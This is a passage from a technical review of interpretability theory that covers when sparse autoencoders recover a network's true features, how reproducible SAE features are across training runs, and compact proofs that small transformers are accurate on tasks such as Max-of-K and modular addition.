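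The last condition, feature balance, requires that no feature be too weak or much rarer than the most common one. The theorem allows the ratio between the highest and lowest feature frequencies to grow only as a power of log n.

Under these conditions, with high probability over the random directions, every feature has its own unit after a constant number of steps, and the cosine similarity between the feature and its unit tends to 1 as the problem grows. The proof starts from a pool of random units large enough that, for each feature, at least one unit starts closer to it than to any other feature. The negative bias keeps that unit inactive on most inputs without the feature. Each step then moves the unit's direction towards a weighted sum of the inputs on which it is active, and the feature makes up a growing share of that sum.

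Relying on lucky starts requires a very large number of units. For 384 features, three per token and a target of 1%, the width formula gives 384 × 100³, or 384 million units. Chen and colleagues used 1,024 in an experiment with those settings. They attribute the difference to interaction between units, which the proof leaves out. In ordinary training, once one unit reconstructs a feature, it disappears from the remaining error and no longer attracts other units. Their simulations still recovered the features, so the width condition is sufficient but apparently not necessary.

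They also tested the algorithm without balance by making half of the features rarer than the rest. With a single group, recovery dropped markedly once the rare features appeared less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. With several groups, the algorithm still found a substantial fraction of the rare features when they appeared less than 0.1 times as often. Grouping offered no clear advantage when the features differed in strength instead of frequency.

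### The algorithm in the proof and the one in use

Chen and colleagues ran the full algorithm on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It differs from the analysed version in almost every component:

| | Analysed in the theorem | Run on Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sparse mixtures of random directions | Activations from code or Wikipedia text, 100 million tokens |
| Groups | One | Ten |
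| Biases | One fixed negative value for all units | Adjusted every 50 steps |
| Output scale | Shrunk towards zero, so units don't interact | Trained, so units interact |
| Activation function | Smooth approximation of ReLU | JumpReLU, which has a jump at its threshold |
| Centring of the input | Fixed at zero | Trained |
| Optimiser | Gradient steps on all the data, with each direction rescaled to length 1 | AdamW on small batches |
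| Width | Set by the formula above | About 66,000 units |

Two of these differences matter most. First, the analysed algorithm doesn't adapt its biases. Chen and colleagues justify this by proving that a unit's values keep an approximately bell-shaped distribution for a constant number of steps, so a fixed bias is enough to set the unit's activation frequency. The proof depends on the feature directions being random. Second, the algorithm shrinks the output scale. This has a larger effect because it removes the SAE's reconstruction from the training update, so each of the many units searches for a feature independently. The theorem does prove recovery, and Chen and colleagues believe it is the first to do so for an SAE training algorithm, but the process it describes is quite unlike the training of a working SAE.

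On Qwen, the full algorithm achieved about the same trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity as TopK, and a better one than training with a sparsity penalty. Neither reconstruction error nor sparsity measures whether the learned features are the true ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even the overlap condition is hard to verify on real data, and they list the assumption of random directions as a limitation. They hope a future proof will assume only small overlaps rather than random directions, as their identifiability theorem does.

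### What an optimal dictionary looks like for any data

The co-occurrence condition excludes every pair in which one feature implies another. For example, all labradors are dogs, so a "dog" feature is present whenever a "labrador" feature is. Dorrell studies what dictionary learning does with such data. Using techniques from Gribonval and Schnass, he derives properties that every optimal dictionary must have, without assuming that sparse features generated the activations.

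Dorrell analyses the standard SAE loss with nonnegative codes and directions of length 1. The codes are optimised freely for each input, so there is no amortisation gap. His main condition relates the angle between two directions to how their features occur together. For features i and j, it shifts feature j's coefficients to have mean 0 and rescales them so that the lowest value is −1. The range these rescaled values cover while feature i is off must then include −c, where c is the cosine similarity between the two directions. The full condition applies the same test to all features at once.

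For a feature j that is active on 10% of inputs with coefficient 1, the rescaled values are −1 when it is off and 9 when it is on. If j is independent of feature i, it takes both values while i is off, so its range runs from −1 to 9 and allows any angle between the two directions. But while "dog" is off, "labrador" is always off too, so the range for "labrador" is the single point −1. This forces c = 1, which would make the two directions identical, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both features as separate directions.

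The sparsity penalty can favor a dictionary that doesn't match the true features. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as two directions at right angles and adds them together for a labrador. A dictionary with these two directions needs two coefficients of 1 to reconstruct the labrador activation, for a penalty of 2. If the second direction instead points along the sum, a single coefficient of √2, about 1.41, reconstructs the same activation. The second dictionary is no larger and reconstructs equally well at a lower penalty, but its "dog" feature stays off for labradors. Researchers call this feature absorption. In a related problem, feature splitting, narrower features replace a broad one.

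So a missing "dog" feature in an SAE isn't evidence that the network lacks one, because the training objective would remove it even if the network had one. Lowering the loss can also move the SAE's dictionary further from the network's own features.

Enlarging the dictionary makes the splitting worse. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary is wide enough, one of the optimal solutions gives each data point its own direction. Points on the same ray from the offset can share a direction, and with a finite sparsity penalty, points close to the offset need none. Under this objective, then, adding directions doesn't make the dictionary converge to a fixed set of true features.

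Dorrell also checked the main condition on an existing SAE for GPT-2. He tested about 14 million ordered pairs, drawn from 3,700 sufficiently active features, and found no violations on the SAE's own training data. He did find violations when he applied the same SAE to French or German Wikipedia or to code. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a local optimum, so passing it does not prove that the SAE has reached one. Passing also does not show that the features belong to the network, because any optimal dictionary would pass.

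### Deriving the linear structure from training

These results all assume that activations are sums of feature directions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) derives that structure for networks trained to classify. It assumes that an unknown invertible function, possibly highly nonlinear, generates the inputs from hidden variables z. The label probabilities are softmax(W*z), where W* is a fixed matrix. The network computes an activation h(z), then applies its own linear readout and softmax.

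They prove that if the network has at least as many activation dimensions as the rank of W*, and training reaches the global minimum of the loss, then the part of h(z) that affects the output equals Az for some matrix A. At the global minimum, the network matches the label probabilities exactly, so its readout must equal W*z up to a shift that doesn't change the softmax output. Because the readout is linear, the relevant part of the activation must then be linear in z.

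The number of hidden variables may still exceed the rank of W*, so Az can be a compressed version of z. Zhou and Klindt show that A then discards exactly the same information as the true compression that generates the labels. If at most k variables are active and the true compression has a spark above 2k, A has the same spark, and each activation has a unique k-sparse code. Sparsity and the spark condition are still assumptions about the world. The theorem also applies to the layer directly before the linear readout, but researchers often train SAEs on middle layers.

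The compression in this theorem comes from the labels. In the usual account of superposition, the network itself has too few dimensions. Zhou and Klindt treat that case separately and prove that with fewer dimensions than the rank of W*, the best encoder is generically nonlinear. In their experiments with a rank of 8, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at 2, 4 and 6 dimensions, and both were close to perfect at 8 and 10. The proof requires the hidden variables to fill an open region of space. Variables with at most k active at a time don't, so the proof doesn't refute linear superposition of strictly sparse features. But the linear structure remains unproved in the situation where researchers most often invoke it.

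Zhou and Klindt present their result as an explanation for why SAEs succeed, but it guarantees a unique code only once A is known, and an SAE has to learn A too. In their simulations, a sparse method fitted with access to the true variables recovered them almost perfectly at every sparsity level they tried. Dictionary learning without that access reached a correlation score of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time, and the score fell notably as more became active.

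## Whether sparse autoencoders on real models meet the conditions

The recovery theorems make assumptions about a network's true features, which nobody knows for a language model, so researchers test these assumptions indirectly. They train the same SAE twice on the same model, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights, and check whether both runs learn the same dictionary of features. If the data allow only one dictionary and training finds it, the runs must agree.

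*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) turns this test into a definition. An SAE is nearly identifiable if any two runs with unlimited data produce almost the same dictionary and almost the same code for every input, apart from the order and signs of the features. Researchers can test this on real activations because the definition doesn't involve the true features.

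### Training the same autoencoder twice

The units of an SAE have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing their units first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by decoder columns gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. This threshold is strict even though it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04.

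Two SAEs with about 32,000 units, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 units, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share rose with longer training and fell as units were added. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty shared more of their features than TopK SAEs did.

An unshared feature may still be a true one, because the model may have more features than the SAE has units, and each run could find a different selection of them. Some unshared features did look meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation predicted its activity well. But if every run drew from one fixed list of true features, the share of features unique to a single run should fall towards zero as researchers add runs. With nine runs, about 35% of features still appeared in only one, and the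 best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, though nine runs are too few to be confident about that limit.

Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE's features are reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features matching the reference was 2.2% at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already very close at 25 million. Because the SAEs were trained on different amounts of data, these figures do not isolate the effect of the seed. In two of the three matched pairs printed as examples, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Runs with independent seeds might agree even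 less.

They also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that all the best solutions share one dictionary and that training finds one of these solutions, but both assumptions are in doubt.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports higher reproducibility. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 units on GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% above, because they used a different model and compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing these unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers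 removed four times as many to allow for their lower activity.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that runs often learn the same subspace but different directions within it. This resembles the earlier case of two features that are always active, where the data determine the plane but not the two directions. The shared subspace is large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the layer's, so the directions can vary widely between runs.

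### The same dictionary with different codes

Two SAEs can have matching directions that are active on different inputs. Suppose each contains two copies of one direction, one active on French text and the other on German. The French copy in the first SAE points the same way as the German copy in the second, but they are never active on the same input. Conversely, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two units can be active on exactly the same inputs while their directions are at right angles. Both cases can occur with perfect reconstruction.

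Nelson and colleagues prove a stronger point in their Theorem 3.2. They construct a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder that reconstructs the data within some error, a second continuous encoder achieves the same error under the same sparsity limit but activates different units on some inputs.

A two-dimensional example shows the idea behind their construction. The dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894), and two units can be active at once. The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions with coefficients of 1, and also the sum of the last two with coefficients of about 0.745. Both codes are exact, and they share no active units. Like the pentagon, this dictionary has a spark of 3.

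A stable dictionary therefore doesn't guarantee stable codes. The theorem doesn't establish that SAEs are highly unstable, although the paper's abstract presents the theory as evidence that they are. The construction puts every direction in a single k-dimensional subspace, which a useful SAE dictionary wouldn't do. Nelson and colleagues also acknowledge that this kind of failure was well known in sparse coding.

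### A restricted isometry property that researchers can measure

RIP would exclude such dictionaries but is impractical to check, so Nelson and colleagues test only the sets of columns that the data produce. For each pair of inputs, they combine the two sets of active units into one set S, because the difference between the two codes can use units from both. S therefore has at most 2k members. D must satisfy the RIP inequality, with a constant δ, for every code on S. If this holds for all pairs of inputs from the data distribution, D satisfies the approximate restricted isometry property, or aRIP. This property can be measured, but it gives no assurance about inputs from a different distribution.

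For a single set, the check is simple. The matrix D_SᵀD_S contains the overlaps between all the directions in S, and the condition holds when its eigenvalues lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Nelson and colleagues measure the average squared distance of these eigenvalues from 1, which for directions of length 1 equals

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j in S.

For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, R is about 79/768, or 0.10. A standard TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had an R of 0.183. Adding R to the training loss as a penalty lowered it to 0.114 in a modified SAE. A learned dictionary can therefore be almost as well spread as a random one, on average, over the sets of directions it uses.

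A low R is encouraging but doesn't confirm that aRIP holds, because R is an average and can stay low when the condition fails. If two of the 80 directions are identical, the condition fails completely on that set, but R rises by only 2/80, or 0.025. The test also saves computation by using the 2k units that respond most strongly to one input in place of the combined set from two inputs.

### What the identifiability theorem requires

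Theorem 3.6 takes two SAEs trained on the same data and concludes that their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to reordering and changes of sign. Its main conditions are:

- Both SAEs satisfy aRIP with the same δ below 1.
- For every feature, some two observed active sets have that feature in common and no other.
- Within each observed active set of k units, the coefficients vary in all k dimensions and fill a region of positive volume.
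- The activations are bounded, and the reconstruction error never exceeds a limit ε.

In the proof, each active set spans a flat k-dimensional patch of activation space. If both SAEs accurately reconstruct the same varied inputs, their patches for those inputs must nearly coincide. Two patches of the first SAE that share one feature meet along that feature's direction. The corresponding patches of the second SAE must meet along nearly the same line, so the second SAE has nearly the same feature.

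The limit on the error is

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)),  with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

Here ζ measures how varied the coefficients are. With k = 40 and an ideal δ of 0, the error can be at most ζ/152. Since ζ can't exceed the length of the codes, that means an error of at most about 1% for activations of length 1. The lowest mean squared error that Nelson and colleagues report on Pythia-160M is 0.148, which corresponds to an error of about 38%. Their best result on synthetic data corresponds to about 3%. The theorem therefore covers none of the SAEs in the paper, including the one that was almost perfectly stable.

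After the paper's acceptance, its authors formalised the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and found that one assumption was too weak. The proof needs k varied inputs that share an active set in the first SAE and also share one in the second, but the original assumption guaranteed a shared active set only in the first. The positive-volume condition fixes this, but the new argument divides the volume among every possible active set of the second SAE, of which there are more than 10⁹⁶ at this size, so the guaranteed ζ and the permitted error are both vanishingly small. The Lean proof omits this step and assumes a suitable supply of varied inputs.

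### Stable on synthetic data, unstable on Pythia

Nelson and colleagues compared four models, each with 4,096 units and 40 active at a time. TopK is the standard baseline. AbsTopK keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values, so its coefficients can be negative. The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, adds the aRIP penalty to AbsTopK, and iSAE-ME also computes its code in five steps instead of one. The researchers measured code agreement by pairing the units of two runs, then dividing the number of pairs active in both runs by the number active in at least one.

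| Model | Code agreement, synthetic data | Code agreement, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

The synthetic data in this table mix independent random directions. About half of the true coefficients are negative, which a TopK unit can't represent, so some of AbsTopK's advantage comes from the choice of data. The rise from 0.487 to 0.997 is more informative. Agreement reached 0.914 when orthogonal matching pursuit replaced the encoder in computing codes for AbsTopK's dictionary. The dictionary was already good, and the one-pass encoder was limiting agreement, as the amortisation gap would predict.

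The multistep encoder reduced stability on Pythia-160M. Two runs of iSAE-ME shared about 22 of their 40 active units, compared with about 23 for TopK and 31 for AbsTopK. Orthogonal matching pursuit gave less agreement than the trained encoders for all four models, so a weak encoder can't be the main problem here. The aRIP penalty raised agreement under matching pursuit from 0.398 to 0.472, as the theory predicts, but it lowered agreement between the encoders' own codes. On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty raised both kinds of agreement, while the multistep encoder again reduced stability.

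Because iSAE-ME reconstructs Pythia's activations best, Nelson and colleagues conclude that its encoder is expressive enough and that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, with different training runs ending in different solutions. They say the SAEs may also be too small for the data. Their experiments don't test either explanation, and both depend on the assumption that there is one best dictionary to find. Pythia's activations might not be sums of a few feature directions, or many dictionaries might reconstruct them equally well, as the reproducible subspaces in GPT-2 suggest. In either case, better optimisation wouldn't make runs agree. The theorem can't show which of these explanations is right, because the errors on Pythia are far above its limit.

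### Agreement on a wrong answer

If there is one true dictionary, meaning one complete set of true features, a method that reliably recovers it must give the same result every time. But stability isn't sufficient, because every run can make the same mistake. For example, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, normally returns the same answer each time it is run on the same data, but those directions need not be the model's features.

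SAEs have shared biases of this kind. The sparsity penalty that merges "dog" into "labrador" pushes every run towards the same merged direction. Every run that reached the optimal weights in Cui and colleagues' analysis would miss the same vanished features. SAEs can also agree because they started from the same initialisation. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had initialised every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection with the same seed, and they suspect that an earlier success in matching features across layers depended on that shared seed.

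A convincing explanation of a feature doesn't show that an SAE meets the conditions either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues, who found plausible explanations for features even when the SAEs were trained on untrained transformers with random weights.

### Controlling false discoveries

A different approach is to test features against a label that comes from outside the SAE. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features that carry information about whether a film review is positive. Anyone who tests hundreds of features will find some that match the label by luck, so the method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. It works as follows:

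1. For each feature, generate a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same pattern of correlations but no additional information about the label.
2. Train one classifier on the features and knockoffs together. For each feature, compute W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
3. An irrelevant feature is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck.
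4. Select every feature with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold at which (1 + the number with W ≤ −t) divided by the number with W ≥ t is at most q.

Enkhbayar applied this procedure with q = 0.1 to the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia-70M and selected 129 of them. By the rule in step 4, at most 11 features had W ≤ −t.

The guarantee requires knockoffs that are statistically interchangeable with the real features, and generating them requires knowing the features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar approximates it with a normal distribution. SAE coefficients can't be normally distributed, because they are never negative and often exactly zero. The 10% limit therefore isn't proved for this experiment.

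The paper describes the other 75% of features as noise or spurious correlations, but that doesn't follow. The procedure limits false positives but not false negatives, and a genuine feature for legal language could rightly fail a test about film reviews. Passing the test also doesn't show that a feature belongs to the network. A direction that mixes several of the network's features can still predict sentiment, so two SAEs with different dictionaries could both pass.

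### Predictions from a theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that true features exist and test the consequences. They postulate that every representation is exactly Az(x), where at most K of the M coefficients in z(x) are active and none is negative. A must satisfy the lower half of RIP for codes with up to 2K active features, so A can't shrink these codes too much. They call the columns of A atomic directions.

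Their first theorem shows that no other dictionary of this kind can describe every input exactly with fewer than K active features, and that a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some input. The theorem requires inputs that include every combination of K features with varied coefficients, and no collection of texts comes close to that.

The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers SAEs that are too small to hold all the atoms. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary with m directions recovers every atom for which

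pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

provided that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary may use K active features, that no atom always implies another, and that the coefficients are well spread. C is an unspecified constant. If prevalence falls as 1/i², the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, which is about 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 if one ignores the constant.

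The theory predicts that features in small SAEs will persist in larger ones, and that SAEs trained on different data will share their common features. Peng and colleagues tested both predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 units had a match in each of five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 units. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

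A third theorem shows that large enough dictionaries recover the activity of both broad and narrow features, such as "dog" and "labrador". Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary can't keep both as separate directions applies when every coefficient is penalized. Here a code can use up to K features without penalty, so merging the two features has no benefit once K is large enough. In one test, recovery of a feature for text beginning with "a" fell as the SAEs grew and then rose again, as predicted. The fall disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, and Peng and colleagues infer that feature splitting may come mainly from too tight a sparsity limit.

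The results support the direction of the predictions but not the postulate. The 70% is far above anything the theorem guarantees, and common patterns in text might persist across SAEs even if representations had no exact atoms. The results are also compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs agree less across seeds, since a larger SAE could contain the common features of a smaller one and fill its remaining units differently in each run.

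## Proofs of accuracy for small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) train a small transformer on a task with a known right answer, work out how it solves the task, and use that explanation to prove that it is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. These proofs are about the network's outputs, so unlike the recovery theorems for SAEs, they don't depend on its true features.

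### Turning an explanation into a proof

The proof consists of a program that reads the network's weights and outputs a number b, and a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b. The argument is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of computation needed to run the program.

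A program that always outputs 0 gives a valid lower bound on accuracy, but a useless one, which researchers call vacuous. A program that runs the network on every input and counts the right answers gives the exact accuracy, but takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation of the network should let us write a program that uses far less computation and still proves that the accuracy is high.

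No explanation covers everything in a network, so wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program uses the value that would hurt accuracy most. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the bound but cannot make it false. The guarantee requires no untestable assumptions about the weights, but it does require a specification of the right answer and a complete description of the possible inputs. In the talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross presents this as a way to trust explanations from an automated system, since people can check the proof without trusting the system.

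### How the network finds a maximum

The task, called Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K whole numbers between 0 and 63. K is 4 in the main experiments. Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random seeds, each with a single attention head and about 8,300 weights. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy over all possible inputs.

The network answers at the last position in the sequence, where three paths contribute to the result:

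- The attention path gives each number in the sequence a score, and the network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is proportional to e raised to the score.
- The output path determines how much each number, scaled by its attention weight, adds to the scores of the 64 possible answers.
- The direct path skips the attention head and lets the last number influence the answer scores directly.

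The answer with the highest score wins.

Gross and colleagues found that the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number. On the output path, a number raises its own score as the answer by about 22 more than it raises the average score of the other answers. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the direct path is weak, with typical entries of about 2.5.

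These averages give a rough idea of which inputs are hard. For the sequence 50, 49, 20, 10, the network puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and 23% on 49, so 50 leads by about 12 points. For 50, 49, 49, 49, it puts 53% on 50 and 47% on the three 49s combined, so the lead is only about 1.5 points, which the direct path could overturn.

### How each piece of understanding removes cases

With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. Each extra number in the input multiplies the count by 64, so there are about 1.1 billion inputs for K = 5 and about 10³⁶ for K = 20. Gross and colleagues estimate that a brute-force proof for K = 20 would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

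They reduce the number of cases in several steps:

1. **Check only simple sequences.** The attention head computes a weighted average, and the worst value of an average occurs at an extreme. Gross and colleagues use this to prove that the network is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain only the maximum, the last number and at most one other number. For 50, 20, 30, 10, these include 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10. The program also assumes the worst order, because order barely matters. That leaves at most about 64³ × 4 cases, or one million.
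2. **Group the small numbers.** Numbers well below the maximum get little attention, whatever the last number is. The program therefore considers only the most harmful of them. If the network would still be right, all the sequences in the group count as correct, and otherwise they all count as wrong. The number of cases is now on the order of 64² × 4, or about 16,000.
3. **Handle the direct path separately.** The program finds the most harmful contribution the direct path could make to each answer and adds it to every case, so it doesn't have to pair every last number with every maximum.
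4. **Simplify the attention scores.** The 64 × 64 table of scores is very close to a single pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The program can keep the main pattern and put a limit on the rest.

In the first step, the proof considers only a restricted set of attention weights, which still includes all the weights the network can produce. If the program instead put all the attention on the worst number, the largest number would get none, and the bound would be 0%.

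Taking the worst case of each part of a sum separately can also weaken a bound a lot. Suppose a total has two parts, y and 10 − y + z, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −1 and 1. The total is never below 9. Minimising the parts separately gives 0 and −1, for a bound of −1, because it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 10 in the second, which can't both be true. We can avoid this by moving the second part's average over z, which is 10 − y, into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the remainder is at least −1, so the bound is 9. Gross and colleagues call this the "mean+diff trick", and it doubles the accuracy they can prove in one of their less compute-intensive proofs.

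The table gives average results over the 151 networks. Here v is the number of possible inputs at each position (64) and d is the number of dimensions in the network's activations (32).

| Proof | Growth in cost | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᴷ⁺¹Kd | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Simple sequences only ("cubic") | v³K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped, direct path separate ("sub-cubic") | v²(K² + d) | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
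| The same without the mean+diff trick | v²(K² + d) | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention scores | v²(K² + d) | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same with the cheapest limit on the remaining error | v²(K² + d) | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes another 16 times less computation, but its guarantee is a further 25 points lower. Simplifying the attention scores doesn't reduce total computation at this model size. All the sub-cubic proofs still multiply out the matrices of the output path, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with less computation.

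Each proof gives a worst-case guarantee for the inputs it certifies. The cubic proof fails to certify 4.7% of inputs, but the networks get only 0.08% wrong, so most uncertified inputs are not errors. The proofs also treat computer arithmetic as exact, and accounting for rounding errors remains future work.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. They also trained 604 networks with longer sequences or more possible numbers. The cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1% for K = 5, 91.4% for K = 10 and 88.4% for K = 20, each in under two minutes. The method therefore works well with a huge number of inputs, at least when the network stays small and its mechanism stays the same.

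### Structureless noise

The main obstacle arises in further reducing the computation the proof requires. The table of attention scores is a product of several smaller matrices. Approximating the finished table by its main pattern leaves only a small error, but computing the table takes a lot of work. Approximating each of the smaller matrices, without ever multiplying them out in full, would take less.

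Each approximation leaves a small error with no visible pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Without an explanation of how these errors combine, the proof has to assume that they reinforce each other as much as possible. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound becomes trivial.

If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.3, so a right answer that leads by 1 point would almost always stay ahead. A worst-case proof couldn't show this, because it has to allow for all the errors having the same sign and adding up to 10.

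Worst-case error bounds get looser with depth. Suppose each layer at most doubles the error it receives and adds at most 0.01 of its own. After ten layers, the bound is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, even if the actual errors mostly cancel.

More research might reveal structure in some of this noise. But Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why the errors don't build up, so the only proof would be a long calculation. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour, though this would give up the certainty of a proof.

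### Adding numbers on a circle

The Max-of-K networks have only attention. Most transformers also contain MLP layers, which multiply activations by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU and multiply the result by a second matrix. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with one such layer of 512 neurons. The transformer adds two numbers modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours, so 30 + 40 gives 11.

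Earlier researchers had worked out most of the network's method. The network represents each number a as a point on a circle at an angle ka, for a handful of frequencies k. It averages the points for a and b, giving an angle of k(a + b)/2. The MLP layer then doubles this angle, and each possible answer c gets a score proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. But the researchers had confirmed the doubling step only by running the layer on every input.

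Yip and colleagues explain the doubling with an exact formula. Integrated over all angles φ from −π to π,

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)).

Each neuron corresponds to one value of φ and contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under this curve. The researchers handle a linear part of the curve separately. The slope of the rest never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's position and width limit its error. The sum of these limits applies to every combination of a, b and c, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of neurons.

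In the main network, the actual error of the approximation was 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency, while the proved upper limits were 48% to 70%. The gap arises because too many rectangles in one region partly make up for too few in the next, and Yip and colleagues know of no way to calculate how much without much more computation.

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks, of which 100 fitted the explanation closely enough for the error calculation. Where the actual error was below 10%, the median upper bound was 40%. They count any bound below 100% as non-vacuous, but their naive method already gives 85%, so using the explanation roughly halves the bound. The proof covers only the MLP layer's error and does not bound the accuracy of the whole network.

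### Choosing between rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to settle a disagreement. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to predict the result of applying two rearrangements of five objects in sequence. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

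Two explanations of these networks already existed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) proposed that neurons respond to particular sets of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to the third place.

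Wu and colleagues concluded that both had found real properties of single neurons but missed how the neurons work together. In their own explanation, groups of neurons represent sets of points, such as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Rearranging the objects only shuffles these points. Changing the input therefore only reorders the terms of a sum, and the network treats all 14,400 inputs alike.

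Their program uses this symmetry as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It runs this network once to find how far the right answer leads the others. By symmetry, the lead is the same for every input.
3. For each input, it limits how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts an input as correct if the lead is larger than this difference.

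The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but its bound was 0% for about half the networks. These poor bounds exposed a gap in Wu and colleagues' understanding. When they looked inside the affected networks, they found that many did not follow the explanation. Some, for instance, lacked neurons for certain pairs of points.

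A similar program based on the coset explanation gave 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues warn that this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because whoever translates an informal explanation into a proof may make needlessly pessimistic choices.

### Attempts on language models

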